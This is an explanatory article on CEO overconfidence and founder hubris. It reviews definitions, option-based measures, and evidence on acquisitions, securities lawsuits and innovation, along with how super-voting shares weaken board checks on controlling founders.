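# CEO overconfidence and founder hubris as risks of unchecked control

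## What overconfidence, hubris and unchecked control mean

A chief executive is overconfident when he rates his own ability, prospects or knowledge more highly than the facts warrant. Researchers in finance, management and psychology have studied executive overconfidence since the 1980s, chiefly because chief executives commit other people's money when they decide what the company builds, which rivals it buys and how much it borrows. In most large companies, the directors can turn down a deal or dismiss a chief executive whose judgement they no longer trust. Some founders, though, hold enough votes to choose the directors, so nobody can overrule them even when they are too sure of themselves.

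### Three ways of being too sure

Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), separated three errors that psychologists had long called overconfidence. Overestimation means rating one's own performance or chance of success too high in absolute terms. A student who thinks she got five questions right on a ten-question quiz, but got three, has overestimated her score. Overplacement means rating oneself too high relative to others, as when the student believes she came top of the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision means being too sure that one's estimate is accurate. When overprecise people are asked for a range that they are 90 percent sure contains the length of the Nile, they give ranges so narrow that the true length falls outside them far more often than one time in ten.

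These errors do not rise and fall together. Moore and Healy's explanation is that people know little about how well they have done and even less about how well others have done, so they fill the gap with what they expected beforehand. Suppose everyone in a class expects to get five answers right on a quiz, but it is so hard that everyone gets two. A student who senses that it went badly might guess three for herself and, knowing less about her classmates, four for them. She has overestimated her score while ranking herself below people who did equally well. If the quiz is instead easy and everyone gets eight, she might guess seven for herself and six for the others, underestimating her score while ranking herself above them. A person who reasons correctly from poor information will tend to make these mistakes even without vanity.

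An executive who faces a hard task, such as merging two companies, may overrate his chance of success without thinking he is better than his rivals, so a test for one belief doesn't measure the other. Common questionnaires also mix different kinds of overconfidence. If a person has to say whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and how sure she is, too much certainty counts as both overestimating her performance and overprecision.

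### Wrong odds and a liking for risk

Overconfidence is also easy to confuse with an appetite for risk. A person who likes risk knows the odds and accepts them, while an overconfident person misjudges them.

Suppose a project costs 100, has a 40 percent chance of success, and pays 200 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. On average it returns 0.4 × 200 = 80, a loss of 20, so an executive who knows the odds and cares only about the average rejects it. An overconfident executive who puts the chance of success at 60 percent expects a return of 0.6 × 200 = 120, a gain of 20, and approves it, even if he has no taste for gambling. An executive who likes to gamble might approve the same project knowing the true odds, because the chance to double the money is worth an average loss of 20 to him.

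The two approvals look alike from outside but need different remedies. Good evidence that comparable projects succeed four times in ten should change the overconfident man's mind, if he listens to it, but the gambler already knows those odds.

It is also hard to tell overconfidence from risk tolerance in everyday judgements about other people. Young men seem to make riskier choices than older people, and many observers attribute this to overconfidence, but *Overconfidence over the lifespan* points out that young men may simply tolerate risk better. By contrast, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that people who voluntarily take large risks more often than not underestimate the odds they face, and that optimistic entrepreneurs often believe they are prudent when they are not.

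The same person can be both bold and timid. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, traced both to a habit of treating each decision as unique. A manager who looks only at the current plan imagines how it will succeed and neglects how similar plans turned out, so his forecast is too optimistic. He also weighs the gamble by itself, forgetting that gains and losses across many such gambles would partly cancel out, so he avoids risks that the company could easily bear. Whether he takes too much risk or too little depends on which error is larger.

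Overprecision can also lead to bad investments, because an executive may forecast a project's average payoff correctly and still be too sure of the forecast. In *Optimism or Over-Precision?*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2016) describe optimism as an error about the average outcome and overprecision as an error about how widely outcomes spread around it. A manager who thinks the spread is narrower than it is underestimates the risk, so he demands too low a return and approves projects he should reject.

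### Optimism, hubris and narcissism

Many finance papers use "optimism" and "overconfidence" interchangeably, as Huang and colleagues note, but the words differ in ordinary usage. An executive who expects the whole economy to boom is optimistic, and could act on that view by buying shares in other companies. An executive is overconfident if he expects his own company to outperform the economy because he runs it, and the facts don't support that expectation.

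Hubris, the Greek word for dangerous pride, is overconfidence combined with power or success. Many studies in finance and management use it as a synonym for overconfidence, but some psychiatrists use it more narrowly, for a change in character that follows gaining power. David Owen, a neurologist and former British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed a "hubris syndrome" in a 2009 paper. In a passage that the British Psychological Society quoted, they linked the condition to power "held for a period of years and with minimal constraint on the leader". If they are right, weak checks help to make leaders overconfident, as well as letting overconfident leaders act on their mistakes. Selten (2023), in *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems*, argues that most people who develop the syndrome probably functioned very well before they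 gained power. Psychiatry's diagnostic manuals do not list it, and Selten concedes that leaders who have it are very unlikely to let anyone examine them.

Narcissism, a personality trait studied in its own right, combines inflated self-regard with a constant need for admiration. *Are you Prone to Hubris?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, says narcissism originates much earlier in a person than hubris, which appears once someone holds a position of power. Narcissism also differs from a mistaken belief about odds. A narcissistic executive might judge a takeover's chances quite accurately and still go ahead because the deal will put him on the front page.

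### Reading overconfidence from stock options

Chief executives rarely take psychologists' tests, so researchers have had to infer their beliefs from their behavior. The most common method in finance examines executives' personal financial decisions. Malmendier and Tate (2004), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, proposed inferring an executive's view of his company from how he handles his stock options.

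A stock option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike price, for a set number of years. Executive options typically last ten years. The executive cannot use them until they vest, which almost always happens within four. If the strike price is 100 and the share trades at 140, the option is "40 percent in the money," and the executive can buy at 100, sell at 140 and keep 40. If he waits and the share climbs to 200, he can make 100 instead.

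An outside investor with many holdings might wait, but a chief executive has good reason not to, because he cannot sell the options and his company forbids him to bet against its shares. His pay and reputation also depend on the company. If the share price falls back to 100, he gains nothing by exercising the options, and the fall may well come in a year when his job is in danger too. A cautious executive therefore exercises his options once they have vested and the share price is well above the strike price, then sells the shares and spreads the money over other investments.

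An executive who still holds such options in their final year has passed up that protection for years. Malmendier and Tate infer that he expects the share price to keep rising under his leadership by more than is justified, so they classify him as overconfident. They call this measure Longholder. In *Behavioral CEOs*, Malmendier and Tate (2015) require the options to be at least 40 percent in the money at the start of the last year. This threshold excludes executives who held on only because the share price was below the strike price, when exercising would have made no sense. The 40 percent figure comes from a model of a risk-averse executive with 67 percent of his wealth in company stock. A variant requires the options to be at least 67 percent in the money in the fifth year and the executive to hold on at least twice.

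Late exercise of stock options is meant to measure overestimation. An overprecise executive underestimates how much the share price will move. Options are worth less to someone who expects small movements, so overprecision alone would be a reason to exercise them early. Late exercise might also reflect inside information, a liking for risk, a wish to postpone tax or inertia, and researchers dispute how well the measure rules out these explanations.

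### What normally checks a chief executive

The board of directors of an ordinary listed company hires the chief executive, sets his pay, approves large deals and can dismiss him. Shareholders elect the board, and can also vote on a merger, put proposals to the annual meeting, sue, or sell their shares. If enough of them sell, the share price may fall so far that a rival buys the company and replaces its managers. Lenders set conditions on their loans and can refuse to lend again. Regulators can block a merger, impose a fine or, in some industries, withdraw a licence. They are often the only check that acts for people outside the company, who may suffer from a decision they had no say in (an external loss).

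These people do not need to be smarter than the chief executive to be useful. In the project above, it is enough for one person who puts the chance of success near 40 percent to have the power to reject it.

Share-based pay is a poor substitute for outside checks on an overconfident chief executive. Companies give executives shares and options so that they gain and lose along with shareholders, which makes sense if the worry is selfishness or laziness. But as Malmendier and Tate argued in 2004, overconfident chief executives already believe they are acting in shareholders' interest. A larger stake in a project they wrongly expect to be profitable will not deter them. Malmendier and Tate suggested a more active board, or limits on how chief executives may use the company's own cash.

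A shareholder with enough votes can disable several of these checks at once. On The Voice of Corporate Governance, a podcast of the Council of Institutional Investors, the Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk explained that 51 percent of the shares gives absolute control of a company with a single class of shares, and that even about 30 percent gives effective control. Super-voting shares, which carry several votes each, give control with a much smaller stake. If a founder holds 10 million shares with ten votes each and the public holds 90 million with one vote each, the founder owns 10 percent of the company but has 100 million of the 190 million votes, or 53 percent. At ten votes to one, any stake above one eleventh of the shares, about 9 percent, gives a majority. A right to appoint most of the directors has much the same effect without special shares.

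The founder in this example can choose the board that is supposed to supervise him, and nobody can buy the company against his will. If the company loses a billion dollars of its value, nine tenths of the loss falls on other people. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019), in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, regard this combination of secure control and a small stake as the main danger. Managers of a company with scattered shareholders risk replacement and takeover. A majority owner is safe from both but bears most of the losses from his own mistakes. A founder who controls a company with a small stake is just as safe, while other shareholders bear most of the losses.

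A founder can keep control with a very small stake. When Snap went public in 2017, its two founders held about 18 percent each, and Bebchuk and Kastiel calculated that the share structure would let them sell down to a combined 2.8 percent and keep control. In 2016, Facebook adopted a plan under which Mark Zuckerberg could have kept majority voting power with about 4 percent of the company's equity, instead of the 12.8 percent he otherwise needed. Zuckerberg's own votes approved the plan, but Facebook dropped it in September 2017 in the face of a shareholder lawsuit. A controlling founder therefore still faces some checks, because courts, lenders and regulators do not depend on his votes.

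American states have recently loosened some of the remaining constraints on controlling shareholders. Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, relaxed its constraints in a 2025 law known as SB21. In *Controllers Unbound*, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) predict that public investors will lose more from this than controllers gain. They describe the constraints in Texas and Nevada as weak too (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). Texas lets boards block most lawsuits that shareholders bring on a company's behalf, according to *Texas, Delaware, and the New Controller Primacy* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025). Texas companies can also opt in to a rule that lets shareholders put a proposal to a vote only if they hold $1 million of stock or 3 percent of the shares and first solicit the holders of at least 67 percent of the votes.

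### Three positions

Researchers disagree about how much harm overconfident chief executives do, and so about how much checks on their power are worth. Some argue that these executives destroy value by overpaying for projects and other companies, and that they need firmer restraint.

Another view is that firms can gain from overconfident CEOs, because overestimating the odds offsets the excessive caution of managers whose careers depend on a single company. If the project above had a true chance of success of 55 percent, it would return 110 on average and shareholders would want it, yet a cautious manager might refuse anything below 60 percent. A manager who overestimated the chance by ten points would put it at 65 percent and go ahead.

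A third group of researchers doubts that the usual measures capture overconfidence. In *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina (2020) raise this question about the option-based measure.

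## The case that overconfident chief executives destroy value

Economists who argue that overconfident chief executives destroy value have found much of their evidence in takeovers. Companies that take over other listed companies usually pay well above the market price, and their own shareholders seldom gain. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) summarized the research of the time as showing that the profits went to the shareholders of the company being bought (the target), with little or nothing left for the buyer's. *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (Malmendier and Tate, 2007) cites an estimate that acquirers' shareholders lost more than $220 billion at the announcement of American merger bids from 1980 to 2001.

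### Roll's hubris hypothesis

Roll (1986) proposed in *The Hubris Hypothesis of Corporate Takeovers* that buyers overpay because their managers trust their own valuations more than the market's. Roll assumed that the market price is usually the best available estimate of a company's value.

Suppose a target trades at 100 and is worth 100 to any owner. Five companies value it at 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120, which is right on average. The two companies with the lowest values cannot buy, because the target's shareholders will not sell below the market price, and the company that valued it at 100 sees nothing to gain. Only the other two bid. The company that valued the target at 120 wins by offering 111, just more than its rival will pay. It pays the premium of 11 only because it overestimated the target's value. Underestimates do not lead to bids, so they do not show up in takeover prices.

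A manager who understood this would ask why the market and all four rivals valued the target lower than he did, and would cut his estimate before bidding; Roll calls the failure to do so hubris.

Researchers can test the hypothesis against share prices. If it is correct, the announcement of a bid should raise the target's value, lower the buyer's, and reduce their combined value slightly, by the cost of bankers and lawyers. If the buyer in the example pays 111 and spends 2 on fees, the target's shareholders gain 11, the buyer's lose 13, and together they are 2 poorer. A merger that made the two businesses more productive would raise their combined value instead.

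Roll reviewed the studies of share prices around takeover bids and concluded, in a passage that Thaler quotes, that they offered "no really convincing evidence against even the extreme (hubris) hypothesis". This means only that the studies had not ruled out the hypothesis, and they had not ruled out other explanations either. For example, if a particular buyer could save money by merging the target's factories with its own, the target might be worth 125 to that buyer, and 111 would be a good price.

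People can also overpay at auction without thinking highly of themselves. In an experiment that Thaler describes, Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other objects, each worth $8, to business students. The students' average estimate was only $5.13, yet the average winning bid was $10.01. In another of their experiments, students bid for a company that was equally likely to be worth anything from nothing to $100 a share to its owners, who knew the true figure. It was worth 50 percent more to the buyer. A bid of $60 a share loses money on average, even though the company's average value to the buyer is $75, because the owners accept the bid only if the company is worth $60 or less to them. In those cases it is worth an average of $30 to the owners and $45 to the buyer. Any bid above zero loses money on average for the same reason, and more than 90 percent of the students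 made one. Other researchers had 69 students play 20 rounds for money and showed them the result after each round. Five learned to bid a dollar or less.

Takeover premiums alone cannot prove that executives are overconfident, because ordinary mistakes of reasoning also produce them. A better test is to group chief executives by what they believe about their own companies and compare the groups' decisions.

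### Too much investment, or too little

Malmendier and Tate first studied how overconfidence affects everyday investment, such as new plants and equipment. In their model, a company that invests I dollars earns an expected return of R(I), and each further dollar brings in less than the one before. With the interest rate set at zero, a clear-sighted manager stops when the last dollar brings back exactly one dollar, or R′(I) = 1. An overconfident manager believes the return is (1 + Δ) × R(I), where Δ is the fraction by which he overrates it, so he stops only when R′(I) = 1/(1 + Δ). If he overrates returns by 25 percent, he keeps investing until the last dollar brings back 80 cents.

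He can do this as long as the company can pay for it with cash and safe borrowing. Once those run out, he has to sell new shares, and his overconfidence starts to hold him back. Investors value the company less than he does, so their price looks too low to him, and selling at that price seems like giving away part of the company.

For example, a chief executive might believe that a project costing 100 is worth 120 when it is worth only 95. If the company has 100 in cash, he goes ahead, expecting a gain of 20, and the shareholders lose 5. If the company has no cash, it must issue shares that he thinks are trading 25 percent below their worth. Raising 100 would then mean giving up shares he values at 133 (100/0.75) for a project he values at 120, so he drops it and the shareholders avoid the loss of 5.

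It can also cost shareholders money. Suppose the next project is worth 104 and the chief executive overrates it in the same proportion, at about 131. That is still less than 133, so he turns down a project that would have made them 4 better off.

An overconfident chief executive who has to issue shares to fund new projects invests too little if he overrates the shares more than the projects. In the example, he overrates the shares by a third and the projects by about a quarter, so he thinks the shares are worth too much to issue for the projects. In the basic version of the model, he overrates only new projects, so he invests too much even when he has to issue shares, though less than he would with plenty of cash.

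In both versions of the model, an overconfident chief executive who is short of funds invests more when cash comes in. Malmendier and Tate tested this on 477 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. They classed chief executives as overconfident if they held stock options too long or habitually bought more of their own company's shares. These executives' investment followed company cash flow more closely than their peers' did. The link was strongest in companies that depended on issuing shares to raise money, as the model predicts.

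The result fits the model, but it doesn't establish that the extra investment lost money. Two older theories also link investment to cash. Selfish managers may spend whatever comes in, and honest managers who know that their shares are undervalued may refuse to issue more. Malmendier and Tate reply that the executives who held their options late did not, on average, earn significantly more than the S&P 500 index. They should have earned more if they had known something that investors did not.

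### Who makes acquisitions

Takeovers allow a more direct test because share prices reflect investors' judgment of a deal within days. In theory, an overconfident chief executive might make more acquisitions than his peers or fewer. He is keen to buy because he overrates what he can do with a target, but he is reluctant to pay with his company's shares because he thinks they are undervalued. He can clearly be expected to buy more than his peers only when the company can pay from its own resources. If he buys more often, the additional deals should lower the average quality of his acquisitions.

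Malmendier and Tate examined 394 large American companies over the same fifteen years. They counted only deals that gave the buyer control and were worth at least 5 percent of the buyer's own value. Chief executives who had held valuable options into the final year before expiry made at least one acquisition in 108 of 662 company-years, or 16 percent. The rest made one in 343 of 3,249, or 11 percent. The odds of an acquisition (years with a deal divided by years without one) were 0.195 for the overconfident group and 0.118 for the rest, which makes them 65 percent higher for the overconfident group.

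Malmendier and Tate compared chief executives who had run the same company, in case some companies both make more acquisitions and attract overconfident executives. At Colgate-Palmolive, for instance, Keith Crane never held an option until it expired and made no acquisitions in the four years the data cover. His successor, Reuben Mark, held options until they expired and made four acquisitions in eleven years. Across the sample, the difference in acquisitions between the two kinds of executive remained when they were compared within the same company.

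Investors reacted worse to deals by overconfident chief executives than to deals by others. Malmendier and Tate measured the change in the buyer's share price, net of the market, over the three days around the announcement. It averaged −0.90 percent for the overconfident group and −0.12 percent for the others. The gap widened to between 1.12 and 1.15 percentage points after they adjusted for the form of payment, the executive's shareholding, board size and whether the two companies were in the same industry. The overconfident group made up about 11 percent of the chief executives, but their bids accounted for $2.15 billion of the $4.39 billion that acquirers' shareholders lost.

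The evidence was weaker for some of the finer predictions. In cash-rich companies, overconfident executives had about twice their peers' odds of making an acquisition, compared with 1.55 times in companies without much cash, but the difference between the two figures could easily be chance. They also seemed to favor targets in unrelated industries, which many economists regard as a poor use of money, but the contrast with deals inside the industry was not statistically significant. The main results, that overconfident executives make more deals and that investors react worse to them, are much firmer.

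An announcement return also measures only what investors expect, and they may be wrong about a merger whose results will take years to appear. Malmendier and Tate argue that such errors should affect both groups of executives equally and so cancel out in the comparison. That is plausible, though investors who already distrust a boastful chief executive might undervalue his deals.

### Empire-building and inside information

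Malmendier and Tate think the executives in the overconfident group believed in what they were doing, mainly because they held on to options they could have cashed in. A manager might also make bad acquisitions knowingly, because he wants the pay and prestige of running a bigger company, even at shareholders' expense. Economists call this empire-building. But an empire-builder knows that his deals lose money, so he should protect his own fortune by cashing in his options as soon as he can.

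This argument works less well when a manager gets something besides money from a deal. *What is the Price of Hubris?* (Hietala, Kaplan and Robinson, 2002) uses share prices during the 1994 takeover battle for the film company Paramount to estimate that the winner, Viacom, overpaid by more than $2 billion. Viacom's chief executive overpaid even though he owned about three quarters of Viacom and so would have borne much of the cost himself. Overconfidence would explain the price, but so would large private benefits, as Hietala and colleagues point out. A man who badly wants to own a film studio may knowingly pay too much for one.

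Inside information is another possible explanation. An executive who holds on to his options might correctly foresee good years ahead, and the same knowledge might lead him to make acquisitions. Malmendier and Tate calculated what the late exercisers would have earned by exercising one to five years earlier and investing the money in the S&P 500. On average they would have done better in each case, although the gain from exercising one year earlier was not statistically significant. The executives who had mostly lost money by waiting made significantly more acquisitions than their peers. Those who had mostly profited did not make significantly more, but the difference between the two groups might also be due to chance. Some of the late exercisers may have had inside information, but it is unlikely to account for the whole pattern.

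A liking for risk fits the evidence less well than overconfidence. It gives an executive no reason to avoid paying for acquisitions in shares, or to buy companies in other industries, which tends to spread risk. These executives were not just forgetful about their finances either, since more than 68 percent of them had made other transactions in their personal portfolios in the two years before their options entered the final year.

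### Premiums and praise

In 1997 the management researchers Mathew Hayward and Donald Hambrick published a study of hubris, or exaggerated self-confidence, in 106 large acquisitions. They measured three sources of hubris: the company's recent performance, recent media praise for the chief executive, and his self-importance. Each source, and a combination of all three, was strongly associated with the premium the company paid. The association was stronger where the board was less likely to resist because a high proportion of its members were company managers or the chief executive also chaired it. On average the acquirers' shareholders lost money, and they lost more when the premium and the signs of hubris were greater.

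Hayward and Hambrick's results bear closely on Roll's theory because they concern the price paid. Their indicators of hubris are more open to dispute. A company that has done well and earned its chief executive good press may have a skilled manager, a lot of cash or an inflated share price, and any of these could lead it to pay more. The finding about boards is stronger evidence, because if high premiums were just what good targets cost, it is hard to see why they would depend so much on who sat on the board.

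*It Takes Two to Tango* (Taffler et al., 2010) examines deals in which the target's chief executive is overconfident as well as the acquirer's. An overconfident target executive overrates the company and holds out for a higher price. The paper describes the meeting of two overconfident executives as a "perfect storm" for overpayment and the destruction of value.

Overconfident chief executives may also get less help when buying companies. Research co-authored at NC State and publicized by the university in 2026 found that they were less likely to delegate responsibility for acquisitions to their teams. It is still unclear whether their mergers turned out worse as a result.

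### Why famous failures prove little

An often-cited example of executive hubris is the internet company AOL's agreement in January 2000 to buy the media group Time Warner. The internet boom ended within months. The merged company reported a loss of almost $99 billion for 2002, mostly because it wrote down the value of its businesses.

People remember the deal because it failed. To learn anything about overconfidence from it, we would have to compare it with bold mergers that succeeded and cautious ones that failed, but people rarely collect those examples. Observers also tend to infer an executive's state of mind from the outcome, so a speech that would have seemed visionary after a success seems arrogant after a disaster.

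It is unclear which side made the mistake. AOL paid for Time Warner with its own shares at the height of the dot-com boom. A shrewd manager who thought those shares were overpriced would have done the same, to exchange them for a solid business before the price fell. The merger may have been a bargain for AOL's shareholders, in which case the people at Time Warner who accepted the shares made the mistake.

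### Lawsuits from shareholders

Overconfident executives may also cause losses through what they tell investors. In the United States, shareholders who lose money after a company makes a false statement or conceals bad news can sue together in a securities class action. They must show that someone misled the market deliberately or recklessly, not just carelessly. An executive who sincerely believes an absurd forecast is not lying, but a court may still find him reckless.

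Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues (2018), in *Executive overconfidence and securities class actions*, expected overconfident executives to face more of these lawsuits. They reasoned that such executives promote projects with inflated expectations. When the projects disappoint, the executives are slow to report it because they are sure they can put things right. Some may even misstate the accounts, expecting a recovery before anyone notices or gets hurt.

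In American data from 1996 to 2012, Banerjee and colleagues found an average litigation risk of 4.5 percent at companies whose chief executives were not overconfident. The risk was about 1.5 percentage points higher, an increase of roughly a third, at companies with overconfident chief executives. Overconfidence among the other senior executives added to the risk. The study counted all the lawsuits shareholders filed, which can include suits without merit, but the results were similar when it excluded those that courts dismissed.

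A more awkward objection is that the option-based measure picks out executives whose share prices have climbed. Those prices have further to fall, and shareholders tend to sue when prices fall. Banerjee and colleagues adjusted the measure for the company's share performance and still found the effect. They also found a pattern around the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 that rising share prices alone would not produce. The act required more independent directors and made chief executives sign off the accounts personally. Before it, overconfidence raised the risk of a lawsuit only in companies that did not yet meet its main requirements, and afterwards the effect in those companies dropped significantly.

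Being sued seems to reduce overconfidence somewhat. After a class action, overconfident chief executives showed fewer signs of overconfidence, and companies that had been sued were less likely to choose an overconfident successor.

### Acquisition waves

The most direct recent challenge to the case against overconfident acquirers comes from Xu, Haleblian and colleagues (2026). In *When Overconfident CEOs Deliver Higher Returns*, published in the *Journal of Management*, they found that overconfident chief executives earned higher returns on acquisitions made during acquisition waves, the bursts of dealmaking that can follow deregulation or an economic shock in an industry. They argue that overconfident executives spend less time investigating than those who doubt themselves, so they can buy the best targets early in a wave, before prices rise and only weaker targets remain.

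An earlier version, in the second chapter of Xu's *Three Essays on Overconfidence* (2024), covers S&P 1500 companies from 1992 to 2018 and identifies 28 waves containing 625 deals. Overconfident chief executives made their acquisitions 0.088 earlier than other acquirers, on a scale from 0 for a wave's first deal to 1 for its last. Their seven-day announcement returns were 2.2 percentage points higher, a gap almost three times the size of the one Malmendier and Tate found in the opposite direction.

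Speed explains only a small part of the overconfident executives' advantage, which shrank from 2.2 points to 1.8 when Xu took the timing of each deal into account. The role of experience is unsettled. In the dissertation, overconfident chief executives moved more slowly and earned lower returns when their companies had made many acquisitions before the wave. In the published article, Xu and colleagues found that earlier experience with large and related acquisitions made such executives faster and their returns higher. The two findings concern different kinds of experience and may both be right, but they suggest different advice to a board.

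The dissertation's results outside waves may be a bigger problem for Malmendier and Tate. In the 13,297 deals outside waves, out of 13,922 in Xu's full sample, overconfident acquirers did not do clearly better or worse than others. Part of the reason may be that Xu's measure is looser. It counts a chief executive as overconfident in any year when the value of his unexercised options, relative to the share price, is in the top quarter, whereas Malmendier and Tate required him to hold the options into their last year. Xu's sample also includes smaller companies and later years, after Sarbanes-Oxley had tightened the rules for boards.

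A board deciding whether to let its chief executive move quickly will find the advantage in waves hard to use. Xu defined a wave as a period of at most six years whose busiest year had at least twice as many deals as its first and last years, so nobody can identify one when it starts. If an executive rushes to buy ahead of a wave that never comes, the purchase falls among the ordinary deals in this research, where overconfidence brought no clear advantage.

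## The case that firms gain from overconfident chief executives

Economists who think companies can gain from overconfident chief executives look mostly at research, new products and other risky projects inside the company, rather than at takeovers. They argue that most managers take on too few of these projects, and that an overconfident manager's choices are closer to what shareholders want.

### Too much caution

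A chief executive whose pay, reputation and career depend on one company has reason to be more cautious than its shareholders, who can own small pieces of a hundred companies. He may turn down risky projects that would make money for shareholders on average.

Suppose a company can choose among projects that each cost 100 and return 250 if they succeed and nothing if they fail. Shareholders who care only about the average return want every project with a better than 40 percent chance of success, because 0.4 × 250 = 100. If the chief executive turns a project down, he keeps a job he values at 11. If he goes ahead, success is worth 20 to him, but after a failure the board dismisses him and he has nothing. He therefore goes ahead only if he thinks the chance of success is at least 11/20, or 55 percent.

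In one example, a project costs 100, has a 50 percent chance of success and returns 125 on average. A cautious chief executive who judges the odds correctly refuses it. If he overrates his chances by 10 points, he puts them at 60 percent and accepts. He still refuses a project with a 35 percent chance of success, which would lose 12.5 on average, because he puts its chance at 45 percent. If he overrates his chances by 25 points, he puts the losing project's chance at 60 percent and accepts both. Shareholders in this example do best with a bias of 15 points, which exactly cancels the manager's caution.

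The best amount of bias depends on how much the manager has to lose. If he were secure enough that a failure still left him with something worth 5, he would go ahead with a 40 percent chance of success without any bias (0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 5 = 11), and overconfidence would only lead him into bad projects. The argument is therefore weaker for a founder nobody can dismiss, although a founder with his whole fortune in one company may still be cautious.

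### Trusting one's own information

Gervais, Heaton and Odean model the argument formally in *Overconfidence, Compensation Contracts, and Capital Budgeting*. The manager in their model overrates the accuracy of his own information, a form of overprecision, rather than overrating every project. He therefore reacts too strongly to both good and bad news.

In the model, a project has a chance of success φ before the manager studies it and reaches a favorable or unfavorable verdict. His skill, a, is the probability that the verdict reflects the project and not just noise, but he overestimates it as a + b. After a favorable verdict, he believes the chance of success is φ + (a + b)(1 − φ), and after an unfavorable one, he believes it is (1 − a − b)φ. Suppose φ is 30 percent and his skill is 0.2, but he thinks it is 0.4. After a favorable verdict, the true chance is 44 percent and he believes it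 is 58 percent. After an unfavorable one, the true chance is 24 percent and he believes it is 18 percent.

With the payoffs in the earlier example, a project with a 44 percent chance of success returns 110 on average, so shareholders want it. A clear-sighted manager who needs a 55 percent chance refuses it, while the overconfident manager accepts. The company could persuade the clear-sighted manager by making success worth 25 to him instead of 20, since 0.44 × 25 = 11, but the overconfident manager would settle for about 19. Gervais and colleagues conclude that the overconfident manager is cheaper to motivate. He is also more willing to work at studying projects, because he overestimates what he will learn.

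These gains depend on the manager having some real skill. If his skill were only 0.05, the true chance of success after a favorable verdict would be 33.5 percent and the project would lose money, but he would still accept it if he thought his skill was 0.4. In the model, companies avoid this problem because they know both the manager's skill and his bias. They don't hire unskilled managers, and they set skilled managers' pay so that those managers invest only after a favorable verdict. When the company keeps all the gains from the manager's skill, more overconfidence always makes it more valuable. Extreme overconfidence harms the manager, who accepts risky bonuses worth less than he thinks. In a model by the economists Anand Goel and Anjan Thakor, companies cannot see the bias, and overconfidence raises a company's value only up to a point.

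Gervais and colleagues argue that overconfidence leads to overinvestment only when companies set pay badly. In practice, boards may often set pay badly because they have to judge a manager's skill partly by how confident he seems.

### More patents from the same research budget

In *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh (2010) tested the view that firms gain from overconfident chief executives, using American companies from 1993 to 2003. They measured overconfidence by whether a chief executive held options at least 67 percent in the money and, separately, by whether the press described the executive as confident more often than as cautious.

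Companies with overconfident chief executives had more volatile share prices and spent more on research and development (R&D). They also obtained more patents, and later patents cited theirs more often. This was partly because they spent more, but they also got more patents and citations for the same R&D spending. Hirshleifer and colleagues found no sign that these companies had lower sales, lower returns on their assets or a lower market value relative to those assets.

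The gains in patents and citations appeared only in innovative industries, meaning those whose patents attracted more citations that year than the median industry's. When industries were classified by citations per company instead, innovative companies with overconfident chief executives had roughly 17 percent more patents than their peers by the options measure and 36 percent more by the press measure. Other industries showed no clear difference.

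The label "innovative" is a little misleading. In Hirshleifer and colleagues' internet appendix, makers of household and office furniture counted as innovative in all eleven years, but chemical and pharmaceutical companies did in only two. The results for innovative industries are therefore not evidence that overconfidence helps drug companies.

Galasso and Simcoe (2010), in *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation*, found a similar pattern in 290 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. They argue that if a chief executive tries something new and it works, people think more highly of his talent, but if it fails, he may lose his job. An overconfident chief executive underestimates the chance of failure, so he is more willing to try. This effect should be stronger in competitive industries, where success is better evidence of talent.

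Galasso and Simcoe found that the arrival of an overconfident chief executive was associated with a 25 to 35 percent increase in patents weighted by the citations they received. Overconfident chief executives also obtained 28 percent more citation-weighted patents for each dollar of past R&D. The effect was larger in industries with thin profit margins, which Galasso and Simcoe treated as a sign of strong competition. In those industries, companies with overconfident chief executives produced fewer patents that mainly built on their own earlier ones, which suggests they were moving in new directions. In industries with wide margins, they produced more patents of this kind.

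The effect was about 42 percentage points larger when the chief executive was also chairman and president. If the relationship is causal, tighter control of overconfident executives would make companies somewhat less innovative.

### Hiring, share prices and missing failures

Innovative companies may be more likely to choose overconfident chief executives, rather than becoming innovative because of them. To test this, Galasso and Simcoe looked at 28 cases in which an overconfident chief executive replaced one who was not overconfident or could not be classified. Citation-weighted patents rose 55 percent more after these changes than after other changes of chief executive. The number of patents rose only 17 percent more, a difference that could be due to chance, so most of the improvement was in how often later patents cited the companies' patents.

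The estimated trend in patenting was already about twice as steep at companies that were about to get an overconfident chief executive, but there were so few cases that the difference could easily be chance. A board might also hire a confident outsider when it decides to put more into research, and that decision would then explain some of the increase in patenting.

Hirshleifer and colleagues also tried leaving out chief executives who had been at their companies only a short time, and the link between overconfidence and innovation remained strong. This makes hiring a less likely explanation, since a company's needs at the time of an appointment matter less as the years pass.

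Rising share prices are harder to rule out as an explanation, because the gains that the options measure depends on may have come from investors who expected good inventions. When Hirshleifer and colleagues adjusted for five years of past share returns, the options measure's link with patents and citations weakened across all companies but remained in innovative industries. They consider this test too strict, because part of the past return may be investors' reaction to the appointment of a good innovator. Among chief executives with at least five years in the job, the link was again clear across all companies.

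Galasso and Simcoe found that patents increased only after a chief executive had revealed his overconfidence by holding on to his options. They take this as evidence that success in research did not make him overconfident. But the order of events would be the same if investors had expected the inventions and pushed up the share price first.

Galasso and Simcoe also could not classify 323 of their 627 chief executives, because they left too soon or their company's share price never rose by 67 percent. An overconfident chief executive whose projects failed early would probably be among them. If there were many of these, the study overstates what a company can expect from hiring an overconfident chief executive.

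### Breakthroughs and the board

More patents do not necessarily mean more important inventions. *When Do Firms Benefit from Overconfident CEOs?* (Kraft, Dickler and Withers, 2023) studied breakthroughs, defined as the most-cited 1 percent of patents, at 331 American high-tech companies from 1995 to 2006. Overconfident chief executives did not produce a clearly higher share of breakthroughs than others.

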